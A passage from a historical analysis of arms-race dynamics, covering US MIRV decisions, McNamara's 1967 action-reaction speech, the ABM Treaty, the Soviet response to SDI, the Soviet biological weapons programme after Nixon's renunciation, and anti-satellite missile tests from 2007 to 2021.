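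The dates only partly support them. The Air Force asked for a new warhead, the Mark 12, in 1962, and the Pentagon authorised its development in March 1964, before the Tallinn photographs. But the first authorised design did not have independent guidance. The Navy's project began in November 1963 as a missile that could get through to defended cities. Both the fear of a Soviet defence and the wish to cover more targets therefore predated the Tallinn line.

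The design is stronger evidence for Leitenberg's view. In November 1964 the Pentagon told the Navy to give Poseidon better accuracy as well as MIRVs, so that it might destroy protected military targets. A warhead aimed at a city does not need this accuracy. In 1967 Paul Nitze, a senior official, compared ten 50-kiloton warheads with one 10-megaton warhead. The ten could destroy ten times as many airfields and other unprotected targets, and 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos.

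McNamara wanted MIRVs partly because they helped him resist the Joint Chiefs' requests for an American ABM system and for many more ICBMs. MIRVs could beat a defence, and they covered more targets without more missiles. The physicist Richard Garwin said that McNamara wanted them because the Soviet Union might one day build an ABM system, while the military wanted them because more warheads could destroy more targets. According to Leitenberg, the Chiefs at first preferred a single large warhead, and civilians such as Harold Brown, then one of McNamara's deputies, reportedly persuaded them otherwise.

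Herbert York, who had argued that the United States could have waited to build the hydrogen bomb, was less hopeful about stopping MIRVs. In 1972 he wrote that several lines of engineering had led to them, including a rocket stage that could release several satellites. If officials had blocked one line, he thought, engineers would have reached the same result by another. Leitenberg replied that "technology supplies the means, not the reasons", since officials had explicitly asked for the weapon and later chose to deploy it. Soviet engineers had shown a comparable ability with their early Venus probes, which released a second vehicle from orbit, but this had not led to Soviet MIRVs at the time.

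The United States would probably have built MIRVs even without the Moscow system or the Tallinn line, because their military uses were attractive enough. Fear of Soviet defences does more to explain the programme's speed and scale than the decision to start it. McNamara's 1966 memorandum projected an American force of 1,683 missiles with 6,931 warheads by mid-1976. It set this force against 800 to 3,250 long-range Soviet interceptors and up to 1,500 short-range ones, while noting that the intelligence estimates contained no such numbers. By May 1969, before any MIRVs were in service, *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* concluded that existing and planned American forces could overwhelm a far larger defence than the intelligence agencies then expected.

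### McNamara's speech of 18 September 1967

McNamara gave his best-known account of the arms race in a speech to newspaper editors in San Francisco, where he also announced an American ABM system. The system was meant to protect against China, but almost three-quarters of the speech was about the nuclear balance with the Soviet Union (Gwertzman, 1967, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*).

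In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), McNamara said that the United States relied on retaliation, and that 400 of its warheads could kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Its forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200. But he also said that "security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". If both countries follow that rule, each arms against a stronger enemy than the one it faces. McNamara had done so himself in December 1962, when, according to Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), he told Kennedy that they should work out how many strategic weapons they needed, double the number and buy that many.

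McNamara said in his passage on "action-reaction" that actions on either side, "or even realistically potential actions", necessarily trigger reactions on the other, whatever either side intends. This includes preemptive development. The claim is too strong because it leaves out rivals that arm for their own reasons and those that exploit restraint.

McNamara also described a different cause, a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry. If a weapon works well, he said, people in many quarters press the government to buy far more than it needs. This pressure comes from inside a country, so it belongs in *g* in Richardson's equations, while the action-reaction passage is about *a* and *b*. McNamara did not say in the speech how much of the race each cause explains.

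He then argued against a heavy system to stop Soviet missiles. It would cost about $40 billion, and the Soviet Union could defeat it by sending more warheads or dummies than the United States had interceptors. The thin system would cost about $5 billion. Pentagon officials expected China to have between 10 and 50 ICBMs by the mid-1970s, which could kill 5 to 10 million Americans, or fewer than a million with the thin system in place. The government later named it Sentinel (LBJ Presidential Library, 2025).

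Defence against China was a real purpose, but domestic pressure helps to explain the timing. The Joint Chiefs wanted an ABM system, and Congress, without being asked, had set aside about $168 million to prepare for production. According to the U.S. State Department's documentary history, McNamara told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system. Rostow (1967) noted in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that the system would also give Minuteman missiles significant protection from a Soviet attack. Moscow therefore had grounds to doubt that the system was meant only for China.

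McNamara warned in the speech that people would press him to expand the system and that the country had to resist. He had predicted in a 1966 memorandum that people in Tampa or Sacramento would ask why their taxes protected New York and Washington but not them. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, expected the thin system to "be thick before long".

The Soviet government did not yet share McNamara's view of defences. In June 1967, at Glassboro, New Jersey, he had explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why an ABM system would set off an arms race. Kosygin answered that his country saw nothing provocative in building one. Time's *The Missing Card* quoted an expert at the RAND Corporation who thought an American system would give Washington something to bargain with.

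Two years later George Rathjens, an MIT scholar who had served on defence science panels, developed the argument in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race*, an article in Scientific American. He thought that recent decisions in both countries might leave each less secure. To break the "action-reaction chains", he argued, each side had to be less uncertain about what the other could do and intended. The Tallinn line fits his argument well, because American analysts could count its launchers but did not know what they were for.

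### The ABM Treaty

In 1969 President Nixon redirected the American system mainly to protecting missile silos and renamed it Safeguard. Defending silos is less provocative than defending cities, because it protects one side's ability to retaliate without taking away the other's. But it uses radars and interceptors similar to those for defending cities, and a government might later extend them to that purpose. Negotiations on strategic arms began that November.

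Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned nationwide missile defences. Each side could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBMs, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced this to a single site each. The treaty also banned developing or testing ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Neither side could give its anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop ballistic missiles, which addressed the kind of fear the Tallinn line had raised. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow system. The United States ran its one site, in North Dakota, only briefly in 1975 and 1976.

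With so few interceptors allowed, neither side needed thousands of warheads to get through the other's defences. Each could also check that the other was complying, because a national defence needed very large radars that took years to build and could be photographed by satellites. If one side broke the agreement, the other would have time to respond, so trust carried less risk. In terms of the two-player example, the treaty raised both the chance that the rival would hold back and the payoff for a state that held back alone.

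MIRVs were harder to control because satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. The best chance was to ban flight tests before either side had finished them, but the Americans had begun theirs in August 1968, more than a year before the talks opened. In 1970 the American negotiators offered to ban MIRV tests and deployment, but only with inspectors on Soviet territory. The Soviet negotiators offered to ban production and deployment but not tests, which would have allowed their engineers to catch up. Neither side accepted the other's terms.

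Leitenberg wrote that the Nixon administration never considered not deploying MIRVs. Garwin recalled that after the ABM Treaty removed the threat of missile defences, officials argued that the Soviet Union would never agree to abandon MIRVs when only the United States had tested them. The treaty would have been a reason to stop deploying MIRVs if their only purpose had been to penetrate defences. The United States had put them on Minuteman missiles in 1970 and Poseidon missiles in 1971, and it continued to deploy them after the treaty.

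The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed ICBMs in 1974 or 1975 and its first MIRVed submarine missiles in 1978. By then the treaty limited American defences, but the missiles' designers had begun work in the 1960s, when the Americans still planned a larger system. The American lead is the most obvious reason for the Soviet programme, and Leitenberg thought it would have been surprising if the Soviet Union had not followed. But Soviet leaders also chose large, increasingly accurate warheads that could threaten American silos, which suggests they wanted to do more than match American numbers or get past a defence.

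In 1966 McNamara's planners worried about accurate Soviet MIRVs, although they had no direct evidence of a programme. Ten years later the threat was real and became an argument for a new American missile, the MX. Even then, according to an official statement that Leitenberg quotes, Soviet programmes were not the primary consideration in setting American requirements. Harold Brown, who had helped promote MIRVs and later became defence secretary, came to believe that the Soviet Union built up whether or not the United States did.

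### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 Reagan proposed a research programme that might eventually let the United States destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", and its researchers studied interceptors, lasers and other beam weapons, many of them for use in space. Soviet leaders said the United States wanted to strike first and then block the retaliation. American analysts reasoned similarly about Moscow. An intelligence estimate for 1983 judged that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their defences against a full American attack, but would value them against a retaliation weakened by a Soviet first strike.

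Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) reconstructs the Soviet response to Reagan's missile defence plan from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. Kataev's notes list about 20 meetings of the Soviet Military Industrial Commission in the third quarter of 1983, none on a subject that could be linked to the plan. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that neither side was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000.

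The defence industry was more enthusiastic than the political leaders. On 15 July 1985 the government approved two large research programmes, D-20 and SK-1000, to create the technical basis for a layered defence by 1995, but it did not commit to deploying one. SK-1000 even included the Mir space station. Most of the main projects were older than SDI, and Podvig thinks their managers grouped them under the new heading to get more reliable funding.

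The Skif project to build a laser for attacking satellites shows how Soviet policy changed. It began in 1976, and in 1985 the government ordered a first flight as early as 1986, even though the spacecraft would be little more than a mock-up. After Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986, Soviet leaders worried that a weapons test in space would undermine their demand for limits on SDI. They cancelled most of the experiments in February 1987 and approved the launch only at the last moment. On 15 May a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit.

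Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo had also asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American defence. The resulting programmes relied mostly on proven technology and were fairly cheap. The table shows what happened to the main proposals.

| Programme | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| D-20, approved 1985 | Ground-based defence of Moscow, other centres and missile silos | A new Moscow system entered trial service in December 1989. Work on its successors slowed from 1987. |
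| SK-1000, approved 1985 | Space-based defence and anti-satellite weapons | Work on Skif stopped by September 1987. There is no sign that other beam-weapon projects continued after that year. |
| Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), approved 1987 | Faster-burning missiles, decoys and stronger silos | The government kept these measures as contingency plans and carried out none of them. |
| Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R"), approved 1987 | Direct attacks on the satellites of an American defence | One ground-based system entered service in April 1991 and left it in August 1993. |
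| Albatros, begun 1987 | An ICBM with a gliding warhead | The government cancelled the missile in 1989, but the glider flew twice in 1990. |

A successor to the Albatros missile later became the Topol-M, which Russia first deployed in 1997. Podvig concludes that SDI encouraged Soviet investment in missiles instead of discouraging it. But the response was smaller than one might expect from the arithmetic of warheads and interceptors. Soviet leaders wanted to reduce their offensive forces, so they were extremely reluctant to respond to SDI by freezing or enlarging them. They also had time, because the United States was still researching a defence and had not begun to deploy one.

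### Whether SDI broke the Soviet economy

The evidence is against the claim that the Soviet Union ruined itself trying to match SDI. Some writers credit SDI with winning the Cold War on this ground, or on the ground that the Soviet Union gave up because it could not afford to match the programme. The most expensive Soviet projects, such as the Moscow defence and the Energiya rocket with its Buran shuttle, had begun long before 1983. Most of the others never got beyond paper research, and those that did were among the cheapest. Military spending was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy, but Podvig found no evidence that SDI or the response to it made that burden substantially heavier. He infers this mainly from how few of the projects were new and how few advanced, and does not give a full account of their cost.

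The claim that Soviet leaders gave up because they saw they could not compete is harder to test. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, writes in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that he always felt SDI had played some role in ending the Cold War and in the Soviet collapse. The programme certainly worried Soviet leaders. At Reykjavik they offered large cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI.

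Soviet leaders dropped their insistence on limiting SDI in 1987, after their experts had shown them that they could defeat it cheaply, and then signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. If fear of SDI had forced these concessions, they should have come earlier, when the leaders were most worried. According to Podvig, moving resources to the civilian economy became prominent in the leaders' internal discussions only in about 1988, after they had made the main decisions about SDI. He thinks SDI delayed disarmament and strengthened the Soviet officials who benefited from the arms race. The Kataev papers are better evidence about weapons programmes than about Gorbachev's private fears, so they cannot rule out that SDI added to his sense that the country was falling behind.

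In January 1993 the American and Russian presidents signed START II, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. In May the Clinton administration ended SDI and turned its office towards defence against shorter-range missiles. START II never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

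## Biological weapons: a Soviet programme that grew after the United States stopped

The United States gave up biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops, while the Soviet Union kept them. In the nuclear race, neither side gave up a whole class of weapons alone. The United States ended its biological programme in 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. About two years later, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme, which continued for two decades in breach of a treaty the Soviet Union had signed.

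### The American renunciation

In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) announced on 25 November that the United States would give up biological weapons, among other disarmament initiatives. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. Officials had concluded that the weapons had little military value because their effects were hard to predict or control and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. None of these reasons depended on what the Soviet Union did, and Nixon asked for nothing in return.

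American and foreign journalists watched the United States dispose of its biological weapons stocks between 1970 and 1972, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). But outsiders could not easily check what replaced the old programme. Nixon's classified order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), still allowed research into offensive uses of disease where defence required it. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four to former weapons laboratories that were to become cancer research centres. The conversion had hardly begun, and he complained that the visit was superficial.

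### A treaty without inspectors

Earlier arms talks had dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. Britain, which had also ended its biological programme, proposed a separate ban on biological weapons. Nixon (1969) supported the principles of the British draft and said he would seek "necessary safeguards". The Soviet government opposed a separate ban until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the Americans. Leitenberg testified to a congressional committee that the two governments removed a ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014).

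The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons, but lets them keep biological agents for protective and other peaceful purposes. Whether a laboratory complies therefore depends partly on the purpose of its work, which satellite photographs cannot show. The ABM Treaty, signed in May 1972, was much easier to monitor. A government that suspected a breach of the biological convention could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

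### The Soviet programme

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since 1928. Leitenberg points out that neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy at the time, so the programme did not begin as an answer to American weapons. By the late 1960s it was stagnating. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the later programme, said that the military command had considered closing it. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. It should have been a good moment for Moscow to give up biological weapons, as the United States did.

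The Soviet government started its biological weapons programme again on a much larger scale. The orders are still secret, so historians can date them only roughly. Zilinskas puts the decision between 1969 and 1971, while Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. A 1973 decree assigned the work to institutes across the government, and a 1974 decree promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation, ran much of the secret research for the military, using the civilian industry as cover.

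The programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of its plants could begin large-scale production within a year if Soviet leaders expected a major war with the United States. A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the workforce at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, about a tenth of the number who worked on the Soviet atomic bomb in 1951.

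In October 1989 the director of one of the institutes defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times to close the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had continued until that March. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their posts. Talks on inspecting the defence ministry's laboratories ended without result in 1996, and the Russian government has since gone back to denying that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme.

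### What Soviet officials said they believed

Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for their history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), who said they had all had to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB told them that the United States was still working on biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. The official story was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories but moved the work to universities and private companies. The Soviet government was itself doing something similar with Biopreparat.

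Soviet officers may also have misread what Americans published. In 1970 a US Army journal printed a doctor's speculation about future biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks the article reached General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the Soviet programme, and that Soviet officers would have taken it as a sign of US policy, because such articles almost always had official approval in the Soviet Union.

Whether the leaders believed the story themselves is less clear. Zilinskas argues that the heads of the KGB and military intelligence must have known from raw reports that the American programme had ended. He adds that military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons. Leitenberg found that Soviet agencies never located any American site where such work could have been going on between 1971 and 1992. But the Americans had also planted false reports among the raw ones.

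### The deception operation

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to send messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme, even though another part of the government wanted Moscow to believe it had stopped. The CIA and the National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

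Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence's deception had backfired. Garthoff, a retired American diplomat and former intelligence analyst, had found a reference to a Soviet decree of August 1967 in the index to closed files, but could not get the decree itself. He described it as reviewing evidence of a large and successful American programme and calling for corresponding Soviet preparations. If his description is right, Soviet leaders were reacting to American work before Nixon stopped it. That work was real in 1967, though the deception may have made it look more successful than it was.

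Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their book, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their stronger claim that the false belief "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by his interviews with former officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both claims could be true if the deception expanded one part of a programme that the leaders wanted anyway.

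The deception could have had a larger effect, because its messages arrived in the period when, according to Zilinskas, the decision was made. There is no mention of it in the Central Committee papers that Leitenberg obtained, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and are weak evidence of what persuaded anyone in 1971. His interviews are better evidence, though few people would have seen the double agent's reports. The operation probably made it easier to argue for the programme, but nobody has shown that it changed the outcome.

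### Scientists, generals and secrecy

Almost all the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed agreed that Yuri Ovchinnikov had done the most to win political support for the new programme. He was an ambitious chemist and Communist Party member who became a scientific adviser to the Politburo in the early 1970s. Western scientists were then learning to transfer genes between organisms, and Ovchinnikov feared that Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not fund ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine.

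Vladimir Pasechnik, the institute director who defected in 1989, said that Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. Pasechnik had only heard about the memorandum from friends. He said that Ovchinnikov had modelled it on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons in 1938. That date is almost impossible, since chemists discovered fission only that December, so the details may have changed in the retelling.

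Other officers thought Smirnov's programme was useless, so he needed Ovchinnikov's arguments. Both men could claim that the Americans would turn the new biology into weapons, and their colleagues could not easily disprove it. Nixon had removed most of the actual threat, but Soviet officials could still cite it to win funds. In Richardson's equations, this lobbying belongs in *h*, the rival's own reasons to arm, even though the lobbyists talked constantly about the United States.

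The General Staff also had military reasons. It believed that the United States was ahead in strategic weapons, and a secret biological weapon might offer a surprise advantage. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and many of the scientists thought China was the intended target. By Leitenberg's account, Soviet aircraft could not have delivered biological weapons to the continental United States outside Alaska, and he found no evidence of a missile warhead that could. The weapons would have threatened Europe and China, so they were poorly suited to answering a secret American programme in kind. They also could not deter anyone while they were secret, but the Soviet Union could hardly announce them after signing the convention.

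Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, including the high chance of keeping the programme secret. Soviet planners judged that chance well. The 2012 history describes American intelligence on the subject in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". In 1979 anthrax escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The Soviet authorities blamed infected meat, and without a right of inspection, other governments could not prove otherwise.

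### How far the testimony can be trusted

Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen scientists from the programme, along with dozens of other people. None of the scientists had the clearance to know how the leadership reached its decisions. They knew their own institutes well, but their views on strategy came from military colleagues. They also had a reason to say they had believed in an American threat, because that belief made their work look like defence. But some of them described the KGB briefings as a crude appeal to patriotism, which they would hardly have said if they were only making excuses.

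The generals who could explain the programme's purpose have said almost nothing about it. Hines's interviews with Soviet military planners are very useful on missiles but do not contain the word "biological". Zilinskas reconstructs the General Staff's reasoning largely from what those planners said about other weapons, and much of it is informed guesswork. He and Leitenberg wrote in 2012 that they could not settle why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against. They have much stronger evidence for the programme's size.

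### Restraint that a rival may not believe

A rival responds to the weapons it thinks the other side has. If Soviet leaders thought the American programme had gone underground, Nixon's decision gave them no reason to cut their own. Meanwhile, advances in genetics gave them a new reason to expand it.

Suppose the American and Soviet programmes in Richardson's equations both start at a level of 20, with *n* = 1, and the American level then falls to zero. The table shows three kinds of rival that would each raise their level to 26. The numbers are illustrative.

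| Rival | *b* | *h* before and after | American level it believes in afterwards | Rival's level before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms partly from fear and does not believe the restraint | 0.5 | 10, then 16 | 20 | 20, then 26 |
| Arms for its own reasons | 0 | 20, then 26 | Any | 20, then 26 |
| Believes the restraint and exploits it | −0.3 | 26 throughout | 0 | 20, then 26 |

The growth of the Soviet programme therefore refutes neither the spiral model, in which a rival arms from fear, nor the deterrence model, in which it exploits restraint. Inspections that convinced Moscow the United States had stopped could have helped to distinguish the two models. The fearful rival in the table would have cut its level from 26 to 16, while the other two rivals would have stayed at 26.

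The programme's later years are some evidence against fear as the main cause. By 1986 Soviet intelligence had searched for a secret American programme for 15 years without finding one, and relations between the two governments were improving. Yet when the Politburo began discussing the subject that November, the proposal was to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else. By then, though, thousands of careers depended on the programme and military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev, so its survival is weaker evidence of why Brezhnev's government expanded it. The lobbying and the search for military advantage explain the expansion better than fear of the United States alone, but belief in a hidden American programme probably made it harder for sceptics to object.

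Nixon's decision did the United States little harm, even though the Soviet Union did not match it. American nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet attack, and the Soviet biological weapons could reach American allies but hardly any of the United States. So even a small chance that Moscow would follow was enough to justify the attempt, as in York's argument about the hydrogen bomb.

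## Anti-satellite weapon tests, 2007 to 2021

China, the United States, India and Russia each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile between 2007 and 2021. Each government could see what the others had done, because foreign radars can track the pieces of a broken satellite. Judging by the dates, the later tests look like responses to the earlier ones, but the governments' reasons are hard to establish because none of them has published a full record of its decision.

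All four used a direct-ascent anti-satellite weapon, a missile that flies up from the Earth without going into orbit. It releases a small guided vehicle into a satellite's path, and the speed of the collision destroys the satellite. Such weapons closely resemble the interceptors used against long-range missiles, according to *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) by Secure World Foundation, a private organisation that promotes the peaceful use of space.

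### The Cold War tests and the pause after them

The Soviet Union began work on an anti-satellite weapon in 1961. Stein (2026) explains in *Taking LEO Off the Board* that Soviet planners wanted to disrupt American command and control in a major war, which was practical because the United States had few satellites. (LEO is low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km.) A ground radar tracked the target, a rocket put the weapon into orbit, and the weapon then approached the target using its own radar and exploded nearby. The Soviet Union tested it about 20 times between 1968 and 1982.

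The United States kept nuclear-armed missiles for use against satellites on Johnston Island in the Pacific until the mid-1970s. In January 1977 President Ford ordered a new anti-satellite weapon without a nuclear warhead, about a year after the Soviet Union resumed testing its own following a four-year break. On 13 September 1985 an F-15 fighter used the new missile to destroy Solwind, an ageing American research satellite, at an altitude of about 555 km. The timing suggests a reaction to the Soviet weapon, though American officers also wanted a way to attack the Soviet satellites that tracked their warships.

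In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space as long as other countries also refrained. In December 1985 the US Congress banned tests against targets in space for as long as the Soviet Union kept its promise, and the Air Force cancelled its anti-satellite missile in 1988. No country destroyed a satellite with a missile again until 2007.

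The pause is one of the few cases in which one side visibly held back and the other did the same. But Moscow gave up little with its promise, because its interceptor already worked, and Congress imposed the American ban against President Reagan's wishes. Development also continued. Besides the improved interceptor that entered service in 1991, the Soviet Union built at least six MiG-31 fighters to carry an anti-satellite missile called Kontakt. The Secure World Foundation considers this system very similar to the American F-15 weapon. According to Soviet documents, it was meant to attack at least 24 satellites within 36 hours. Lack of money in the 1990s ended or suspended most of this work.

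### Altitude and debris

The table compares the four later tests. The figures for China and India come from Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025), and most of the figures for Russia come from the foundation's 2024 fact sheet.

| Date | Country and target | Interceptor | Altitude | Tracked pieces | How long the debris lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2007 | China: FengYun-1C, an old weather satellite | SC-19 | 865 km | 3,533 | 2,535 pieces still in orbit in early 2025 |
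| 20 February 2008 | United States: USA-193, a failed spy satellite | Modified SM-3, fired from a ship | About 250 km | About 175 | All down by late 2009 |
| 27 March 2019 | India: Microsat-R, launched that January | PDV Mk-II | About 300 km | 130 | Last piece down in June 2022 |
| 15 November 2021 | Russia: Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet military satellite | Nudol | 470–480 km | Over 1,800 | About 67 pieces left in February 2024 |

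How long debris stays in orbit depends largely on its altitude, because traces of air in low orbit slow it until it falls. The air at 865 km is more than a thousand times thinner than at 300 km. Over 70 per cent of the tracked Chinese fragments were therefore still in orbit 18 years after the test, while fewer than 4 per cent of the Russian ones remained after 27 months. High solar activity also helped to clear the Russian debris by expanding the upper atmosphere.

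A collision throws some fragments much higher than the satellite. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* reported that pieces of Cosmos 1408 reached 1,440 km. But each fragment's new orbit passes through the point of the collision, so its lowest point can be no higher than that. A piece of the Indian satellite that rose to 1,000 km still dropped to about 300 km on every orbit and lost speed there. Indian officials had said all the debris would fall within 45 days, but the last tracked piece took more than three years.

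Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 6,904 tracked pieces of debris from all anti-satellite tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. Most of those must come from the Chinese test.

### China and American satellites

China's dedicated anti-satellite work began in 1970, as part of a missile defence programme that it closed in 1980. The Soviet Union plausibly prompted this early work, since it had been testing its own interceptor for two years and had fought China along their border in 1969. In 1995 Chinese engineers started to develop a vehicle that destroys its target by colliding with it. The SC-19 missile flew in 2005 and 2006 without hitting a satellite, then destroyed FengYun-1C on its third known flight. The New York Times later reported that American officials had known about the test in advance and kept silent.

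By the 1990s, the more likely reason for China's anti-satellite work was the United States, whose forces relied on satellites to communicate, navigate and find targets. The Secure World Foundation thinks China sees anti-satellite weapons as a way to secure its freedom of action and deter American operations in its region. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* gives a similar account. Both are judgements from outside China, and the Space Force has an interest in justifying its budget. The foundation also thinks competition between Chinese organisations may explain why the country has so many different programmes.

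Missile defence also worried China. The United States had left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and begun to deploy interceptors, while China had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. But the American satellites that detect missile launches orbit at about 36,000 km, far beyond the SC-19's reach. The missile could threaten the reconnaissance satellites in low orbit that American forces would use to find Chinese ships and launchers in a war over Taiwan. It was therefore better suited to disrupting American reconnaissance than to defeating missile defences, although it might also have been useful against space-based interceptors.

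China was reacting mainly to American satellites. The United States had not had a dedicated anti-satellite missile since 1988, but its restraint did not remove China's motive to build one.

### The American interception

USA-193 was launched in December 2006, a month before the Chinese test, and failed soon afterwards. By February 2008 it was about to fall to Earth with roughly 450 kg of hydrazine, a toxic fuel, in its tank. President Bush ordered the Navy to shoot it down, and officials announced the plan on 14 February. They said the aim was to burst the tank before it reached the ground and hurt someone, and denied that the shootdown was a response to China.

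Some facts support their account. The Navy waited until the satellite was low enough for the debris to fall quickly, and a fuel tank from the space shuttle Columbia had reached the ground in 2003. But satellites and rocket stages had been falling for decades without a confirmed death, and the fuel would have threatened only a small area around the tank. Critics, including the physicist Yousaf Butt, argued that the tank would probably have broken up on the way down. They suspected that the government wanted to show what its missile defences could do or to prevent secret equipment from landing abroad.

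The satellite failed by accident before the Chinese test, so the United States could not have planned the interception from the start as a reply to China. The Chinese test may still have made American officials keener to take the opportunity. Whatever their motive, they showed that the Navy could adapt a missile defence interceptor within weeks to hit a satellite. The Secure World Foundation (2025) notes that the United States has no acknowledged direct-ascent anti-satellite programme but has interceptors in service designed to hit missiles in space. Chinese and Russian planners have to allow for those interceptors whether or not Washington calls them anti-satellite weapons.

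### India and the fear of a ban

India's interest in anti-satellite weapons grew after the Chinese test. By 2010 the head of its defence research agency had said publicly that India was developing the necessary technology. The government reportedly decided on a test only in 2017, which gave engineers about 20 months to prepare. A first attempt on 12 February 2019 failed. The civilian space agency launched the target without knowing what it was for.

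The 12-year gap between the Chinese and Indian tests suggests that China's test gave India a reason to want the weapon but did not determine when India tested it. The Secure World Foundation thinks a prime motive was to have a proven weapon before any treaty could ban such tests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised as nuclear powers only states that had already tested a bomb. India first tested one in 1974, so the treaty has never recognised India as a nuclear power, and Indian officials still resent this. They did not want a treaty on space weapons to exclude India in the same way. A proposed ban can therefore encourage a state to test if it expects the ban to exempt states that have already done so.

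Prestige and domestic politics also helped motivate India's test. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the result on television two weeks before a general election began. A year later the defence minister said the test had made India "the 4th Space Power in the world". The head of the research agency said India needed no more tests at that altitude, though he did not rule out tests in higher orbits.

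### Russia's revival of its programme

In March 2009 Valentin Popovkin, a Russian deputy defence minister, told reporters that Russia was working on anti-satellite weapons because it could not just watch while other countries did so. China had intercepted a satellite two years earlier, and the United States one year earlier. In August 2009 the Russian defence ministry gave the arms manufacturer Almaz-Antey a contract for Nudol, the missile that later destroyed Cosmos 1408. The Russian air force also announced that year that it would bring back the MiG-31 to carry anti-satellite weapons. Popovkin was speaking publicly, so he may have been justifying a programme that his ministry wanted anyway.

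Russia's Nudol may come from plans that Soviet engineers began in the mid-1980s for a successor to the Moscow missile defence system. The Secure World Foundation doubts that Russian policy is mainly a response to American moves, and thinks Russian strategists more probably see space as a natural place for competition and conflict. Both explanations can be true if the events of 2007 and 2008 helped win funding for projects Russian designers already had in mind.

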